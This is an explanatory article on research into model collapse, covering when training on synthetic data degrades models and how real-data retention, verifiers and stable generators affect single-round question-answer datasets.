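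Schaeffer and colleagues predict that average performance will not collapse, because developers keep their old data, collect more and filter it better. Meta, for example, trained the first version of Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens and the third on 15 trillion. The researchers do expect models to lose rare data, though how much and how fast is unclear. Several of them also worked on the accumulation experiments, so they are partly judging their own results. Their forecast is still the most reasonable reading of the evidence, and it fits well with the missing glasses in the accumulated face images.

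### Results that point the other way

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) presents the strongest challenge. It found that collapse can occur even if only 1% of the training data is synthetic. "Collapse" here means that a model stops improving as its dataset grows, not that its output turns to nonsense.

The paper's main example is linear regression on a mixture of real and synthetic data. Suppose the real data follows weights *w*₁, the synthetic data follows slightly different weights *w*₂, and a share *p* of the data is synthetic. With unlimited data, the fitted weights are the weighted average of the two, which differs from the true weights *w*₁ by *p*(*w*₂ − *w*₁). Adding more data in the same proportions therefore cannot reduce the squared error below a level proportional to *p*².

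This floor can be very low. At 10% synthetic data, it is one-hundredth of the squared error of a model trained only on synthetic data, and at 1% it is one ten-thousandth. A developer would need a lot of good real data to reduce other errors enough for the floor to matter.

The result differs from Turgeman and Tirer's finding that even 99% generated data allows eventual convergence because the two studies assume different generators. Turgeman and Tirer generate data from the latest fitted curve, which improves as real data arrives, so its output gets closer to the truth. Dohmatob and colleagues assume that the synthetic data always deviates in the same way, as it would from a generator with systematic errors and no further training, such as GPT-4 writing a question-answer dataset.

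Dohmatob and colleagues also found that poor synthetic data usually harms larger models more, because they fit its peculiarities more closely. The trend can reverse once a model is large relative to its dataset. They confirmed the general pattern by training GPT-2 models on children's stories, but these models are tiny by current standards. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested a single round of synthetic data at a larger scale and found that it doesn't necessarily make models worse. Mixing natural text with rephrased text worked well, while generated textbooks often made the model worse even when most of the data was natural.

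Another objection is that keeping the real data only delays collapse. Alemohammad and colleagues concluded this in 2023 from image generators whose error doubled by the fifth round. Gerstgrasser and colleagues noticed that the error in the same graph then leveled off. They defined collapse as unlimited growth in error, so they did not count this as collapse, while Alemohammad's team used a stricter definition that counted any increase. A doubled error is a poor result, but "delays" is hard to defend when the error has stopped rising.

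A study by Martínez and colleagues is harder to dismiss, because their image generators deteriorated quickly even with accumulation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that this seemed to happen only when each round added twice as much synthetic data as the whole existing pool. After three such rounds, less than 4% of the pool would be original. Nobody has fully explained the failure, but it probably comes from kinds of error that the simple theory leaves out, since the 98% limit for the normal distribution holds for batches of any size.

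A developer who keeps all the data but has a fixed budget may train on a random sample of constant size. As the pool grows, the original data makes up a shrinking share of that sample. *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan et al., 2025) found that performance in this setting declined gradually instead of explosively. Always including the original data in the sample would be a sensible precaution.

Theoretical results also differ on how much synthetic data is safe. Fu et al. (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, find that a constant share of real data is enough for convergence, in line with Turgeman and Tirer. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) instead describes a task-dependent upper limit beyond which a model collapses. Some of these limits come from proofs that a certain share of real data is sufficient, and Schaeffer and colleagues warn against treating such proofs as evidence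 that a smaller share must fail. There is less dispute about training only on the previous model's output. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) proves for a simple language model that this always ends in collapse.

Outside information can also come from checking the training data. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* found that retraining on synthetic data need not cause collapse if an external verifier, either a person or a better model, checks the data. When a verifier rejects a false answer, it uses knowledge that the generator lacked, and the next model benefits. A verifier with the same blind spots as the generator would contribute much less. No verifier can restore a rare fact that the generator no longer produces, so a developer who plans several rounds of retraining also needs to keep the original documents.

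## Does model collapse threaten a dataset generated once?

A dataset that GPT-4 generated once from real documents can lose rare facts and pass on errors, but these problems don't build up because the process isn't repeated. The table compares it with the language-model experiment by Shumailov and colleagues, in which the problems did build up.

| | Collapse experiment | Dataset generated once |
|---|---|---|
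| Rounds | Nine generations, each trained on the one before | One |
| Real text | None after the first round in the worst case | Every pair starts from a real document |
| Generator | The student's own predecessor, with 125 million parameters | Usually a much stronger model |
| Filtering | None | Rules, judge models and sometimes people |
| A mistake | The next model learns it and writes more text based on it | It stays in a file, where someone can find and delete it |

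The risk of collapse depends mostly on the number of training rounds and whether the real text is kept. Fitting a bell curve to 100 samples reduces the variance by 1% on average, which is negligible in one round but adds up over many. If GPT-4 skipped a fact, the source document still contains it. A stronger generator starts with fewer errors, but a long enough chain of models could still lose information that the first model had.

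Under one definition, a single round of training is enough for collapse. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) applies the term whenever a model trained on generated data does worse than its generator. That makes sense when the two models are alike. But a student with 7 billion parameters will nearly always do worse than GPT-4, however good the question-answer pairs are, so a developer learns more by comparing the student's performance before and after fine-tuning.

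### A generator that does not change

A model trained only on generated data need not collapse if the source of that data is stable, as Wu, Zhou and Su showed in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026). They draw a network with an arrow from each source to every model that trains on its output. In each round, the models with incoming arrows retrain on new samples and discard the old ones. A model with no incoming arrows never changes and counts as a stable source, as real data does.

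In the example, models 1 and 2 never change. Model 3 learns from both, and model 6 learns from model 3. Neither collapses, although model 6 does not learn directly from model 1 or 2. Model 4 learns only from itself and collapses. Model 5 learns from models 2 and 4 and also collapses, because learning from model 2 does not cancel the errors it inherits from model 4.

A fixed version of GPT-4 is a stable source in this sense, and a student trained on its pairs is in the position of model 3. But stable does not mean accurate. Suppose a generator's idea of some average is off by 0.1*σ*, where *σ* is the spread of its answers, and a student estimates the average from 100 of them. The student's expected squared error is

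(0.1*σ*)² + *σ*²/100 = 0.02*σ*²

If a hundred students all learn from the same generator, the hundredth has the same expected error as the first. If each student instead learns from the one before, and the spread stays the same, the hundredth has an expected squared error of 0.01*σ*² + 100 × 0.01*σ*², or 1.01*σ*². Students inherit the generator's own error in both cases.

The proofs cover linear regression and related statistical methods, and the experiments on real data used two standard sets of small images. The theory assumes that all the models have the same target. The theory explains why distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, doesn't have to end in collapse, but it can't predict how many facts a language model will lose.

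### How the loop can start again

A developer who fine-tunes a student on GPT-4's pairs may later use that student as a generator, because it is cheap to run and has already been trained on the subject. Doing this once resembles the link from model 3 to model 6. If the developer then keeps retraining the student on its own answers, it becomes model 4.

Rewriting an old dataset has a similar effect. GPT-4 is no longer generally available, so a developer who wants more pairs might ask a new model to paraphrase the old ones instead of returning to the documents. If each rewrite introduces errors into 3% of the correct pairs and corrects none of the wrong ones, a dataset that starts with no errors will have 14% of its pairs wrong after five rewrites and 26% after ten. If the developer generates the pairs from the documents each time, the error rate stays at 3%.

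GPT-4 may also have been trained on generated text. Without details of its training data, a dataset maker cannot tell how many earlier rounds of training on generated text there were. Wu and colleagues point out that a student model's output can even reach the web and help train its former teacher.

Models may have written some of the source documents too. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 490,000 English-language pages from the Common Crawl web archive through an AI-text detector. In the July 2026 sample of 10,000 pages, 10% showed significant signs that AI had written or edited them. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%. Only 10% to 15% of pages have a date in their code, and Pew Research Center, which published the study, warns that these pages are not a random sample of the web.

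The share of pages flagged varies widely by type of website. In samples from 2026, the detector flagged 9.4% of pages on .com addresses, 4.6% on .org, 1.0% on .edu and 0.8% on .gov (about five of 669 pages). It also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, so most of the flagged .edu and .gov pages could be false alarms.

A developer who works from official leaflets has less reason to worry about model-written text than one who collects company blogs. But model-written pages can be accurate, and people can also make factual errors, such as placing Kilimanjaro in Kenya instead of Tanzania. For a dataset generated once, checking whether the source is right matters more than finding out who wrote it.

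### Do factual answers survive?

Most collapse experiments measure how well a model predicts text, which is a weak test of whether it still gets facts right. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) reports the experiment that most resembles a question-answer dataset. In each of five rounds, Qwen3-1.7B answered 3,000 questions from memory and was then trained on its own unfiltered answers. Its accuracy on 600 separate multiple-choice questions fell only slightly, from 57.3% to 56.7%, or about four questions.

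The damage was that the model's confidence became a less reliable sign of accuracy. The model grew more confident in its answers overall, but accuracy among the 20% it was most confident in fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. A developer who uses confidence to decide which answers to keep would let more mistakes through after each round.

Training on one's own output does not have to cause this. If *p*(*y*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y*, the average push from training on exact samples of its answers is zero:

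Σ *p*(*y*) ∇log *p*(*y*) = ∇ Σ *p*(*y*) = 0

The symbol ∇ stands for how a quantity changes as the parameters change, and the probabilities always add up to 1. The loop departed from this ideal by training on each answer twice, which caused most of the sharpening, and by leaving out unlikely words when sampling. With these settings, the entropy of the model's answers, a measure of how varied its word choices are, fell by 60% over four rounds. With a single pass and exact sampling, entropy stayed level, though Sumit and colleagues ran that version only once.

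*Knowledge Collapse in LLMs* (Keisha, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found much heavier losses. The researchers followed Gemma 3 1B, a small Google chat model, through about 15 generations of training on 8,000 short blocks of Wikipedia text. The previous generation had written 25%, 50% or 100% of the text. After each generation, the model answered 500 four-option multiple-choice questions on history, geography, religion and general facts.

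When all the text was generated, accuracy soon dropped to about the level of guessing and the output turned to gibberish. With smaller shares of generated text, the model kept answering in the right form while its accuracy declined. One question asks what the Spanish wanted in America, according to a passage about Hernando Cortés. When 25% of the text was generated, the model correctly chose more territory in generation 4, but in generation 6 it answered with a probability of 0.94 that they were escaping oppression at home.

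The subject of the text also mattered. Accuracy on world religions fell by 0.84 percentage points per generation with general Wikipedia text (nearly 12 points over 14 generations), but by only 0.05 points per generation with text chosen for its relevance to religion. This is encouraging for datasets about one subject, but Keisha and colleagues tested this only for religion.

The study reports no run on real text alone, which leaves open whether repeatedly training a chat model on fragments of Wikipedia would make it worse at answering questions even if people wrote every word. Some of the numbers also conflict. The untrained model gets the Cortés question right in two columns of a table and wrong in the third, and the appendix gives a mean accuracy of 72% for one type of prompt on a test whose chart ends at 35%. The pattern of confident wrong answers is plausible, but these conflicts make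 the exact rates hard to trust.

Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *ForTIFAI*, found nearly the opposite pattern. At each of six stages, the latest model regenerated all the earlier text, and the researchers added a new batch of human-written text. They compared standard training with truncated cross-entropy, which ignores any token that the model already gives a probability above 0.9. The table gives scores for Llama-3.2-1B on Wikipedia text.

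| Test | Standard, first stage | Standard, last stage | Truncated, first stage | Truncated, last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from the training text | 64.0% | 69.2% | 64.8% | 71.4% |
| Grammar | 75.1% | 63.3% | 76.8% | 63.6% |
| Common sense | 58.5% | 45.7% | 61.8% | 48.4% |

Here grammar got worse but the factual score rose, probably because every stage brought new human text and more training. But factual accuracy fell on the oldest batch, which the models had rewritten at every stage. It dropped below 75% between the first and second rewrites with standard training, and after three rewrites with the truncated version.

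The claim that the method lets a model tolerate 2.3 times as much synthetic data comes from that comparison. *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) repeats the figure in an account of the study in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence*. The figure depends on the cutoff, and the preprint's conclusion gives 1.7 instead.

The method also does not remove false answers. If a student gives the false answer "Kenya" a probability of 5%, that is well below the threshold, so the student still trains on it. Truncated cross-entropy may slow the narrowing of a model's output over several rounds, but a developer with a single dataset still needs to check the facts.

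In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues say that the evidence on the severity of collapse is fragmented, partly because studies measure different things. These three experiments fit that description because they used different training text, shares of human writing and tests. All the scores given here come from models with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

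### Several models instead of one

Using several models can slow the decline, but the benefit takes a few rounds to appear. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. After each round they pooled the copies' output, shuffled it and divided it again. They tested two model families, OPT-125m and GPT-2, and measured how well the models predicted real text.

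| Rounds counted | Best number of models, OPT-125m | Best number of models, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| First two | 1 | 1 |
| All ten | 4 | 4 |

With one model, performance was best at the start and then fell quickly. With 16 models, performance began poorly because each model had only a sixteenth of the text, but it improved later. When Hodel and West used a version of OPT with 350 million parameters, 16 models did best over ten rounds. Replacing 10% of the generated text with real text in each round helped, but it hardly changed which number of models did best.

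The first row applies to a dataset generated once, and it gives no reason to split the pairs among several students. Splitting the text also meant that each model trained less per round, which may account for part of the later benefit. The main experiment did not combine different generators, such as GPT-4 and Claude, or test factual answers. The better reason to use a second model family on a single dataset is that it can expose the first family's consistent errors.

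### What a verifier adds

Feng and colleagues showed that unfiltered output can contain many good answers that the model's own ranking often fails to pick out. They trained a small model on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of 5-by-5 matrices, a task whose answers a program can check. Its answers were within 1% of the correct values 20.2% of the time. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was that close 60.4% of the time, but the candidate it ranked highest was that close only 19.2% of the time.

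A new model trained on 10 million of these unfiltered answers did worse than the generator. When a perfect verifier filtered the answers, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model beat the generator even when the verifier kept all the good answers and about half of the bad ones.

Their theory explains why such a weak filter can work. Suppose a student is learning one rule that sorts examples into two groups, and a share *p* of the generated labels is wrong. The verifier keeps a share *φ* of the right labels and *ψ* of the wrong ones. With unlimited data, the student learns the right rule if the right labels that remain outnumber the wrong ones:

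(1 − *p*)*φ* > *pψ*, or *p* < 1 / (1 + *ψ*/*φ*)

Without a filter, the limit is 50% wrong labels. The judge in the earlier example kept 90% of the good pairs and 20% of the bad ones, which would raise the limit to 82%. But this works only because every example concerns the same rule. In a dataset of separate facts, a thousand correct answers about other hospitals do not fix a wrong one about Harrowmere's heart monitor.

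A stronger model can be a worse verifier. In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to summarize news and used it to write summaries for more articles. They kept the summaries that were most predictable according to a model's probabilities. A student trained on the summaries selected using Llama-2 itself beat the generator, while selecting with Llama-3, which wrote better summaries, worked about as well as choosing at random. Llama-3 supplied only probabilities and did not compare the summaries with the articles as a judge model would, so the result is a warning about probability-based filters, not judge models in general.

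### When the verifier is wrong

With verification, repeated training can improve a model instead of degrading it. For linear regression, Sheen and Zhou prove that the original model's errors shrink by a constant factor each round if the verifier is strict enough relative to the randomness of the answers. If the verifier is too lenient, the errors cannot shrink quickly.

A calculation shows why. Suppose the average wait at a clinic is 48 minutes, but a model's answers average 54, with a standard deviation of 10. A verifier keeps only answers within 5 minutes of the true average. The next model learns the average of the accepted answers and generates new answers with the same standard deviation. The last column shows what happens if the verifier wrongly takes the average to be 50 minutes.

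| Round | Model's average, accurate verifier | Model's average, biased verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| 1 | 48.5 | 50.3 |
| 2 | 48.0 | 50.0 |

When *δ* is much smaller than *σ*, each round leaves roughly *δ*²/(3*σ*²) of the distance to the verifier's value, where *δ* is the tolerance and *σ* is the standard deviation. Here that is about 8%. A verifier that accepted anything within 20 minutes would remove only about a quarter of the distance in the first round. The calculation assumes that enough answers pass to make random variation negligible. Sheen and Zhou's result for repeated training also requires updating all the model's weights, whereas training with small LoRA add-ons does not update them all.

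The model with the biased verifier settles at 50. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* reaches the same conclusion for a broader case. Early rounds help because filtering removes random variation, but the model eventually converges on the verifier's estimate of the truth.

*Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* proves, under its assumptions, that a model can avoid collapse without an outside verifier by keeping only the answers it is confident about. The model can still be wrong, because it can be confident about an error it makes every time. In a single run, Sumit and colleagues kept the more confident half of each round's answers, and the model became even more overconfident.

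A verifier has most of its influence in the first round, so its bias also matters for a dataset generated once. In the example, the biased verifier still helped, because 50 is closer to the truth than 54. If the generator's answers had averaged 48.5, the same verifier would have moved the next model to 49.9. A developer who switches to a better generator but keeps an old verifier could therefore get a less accurate student after a single round.
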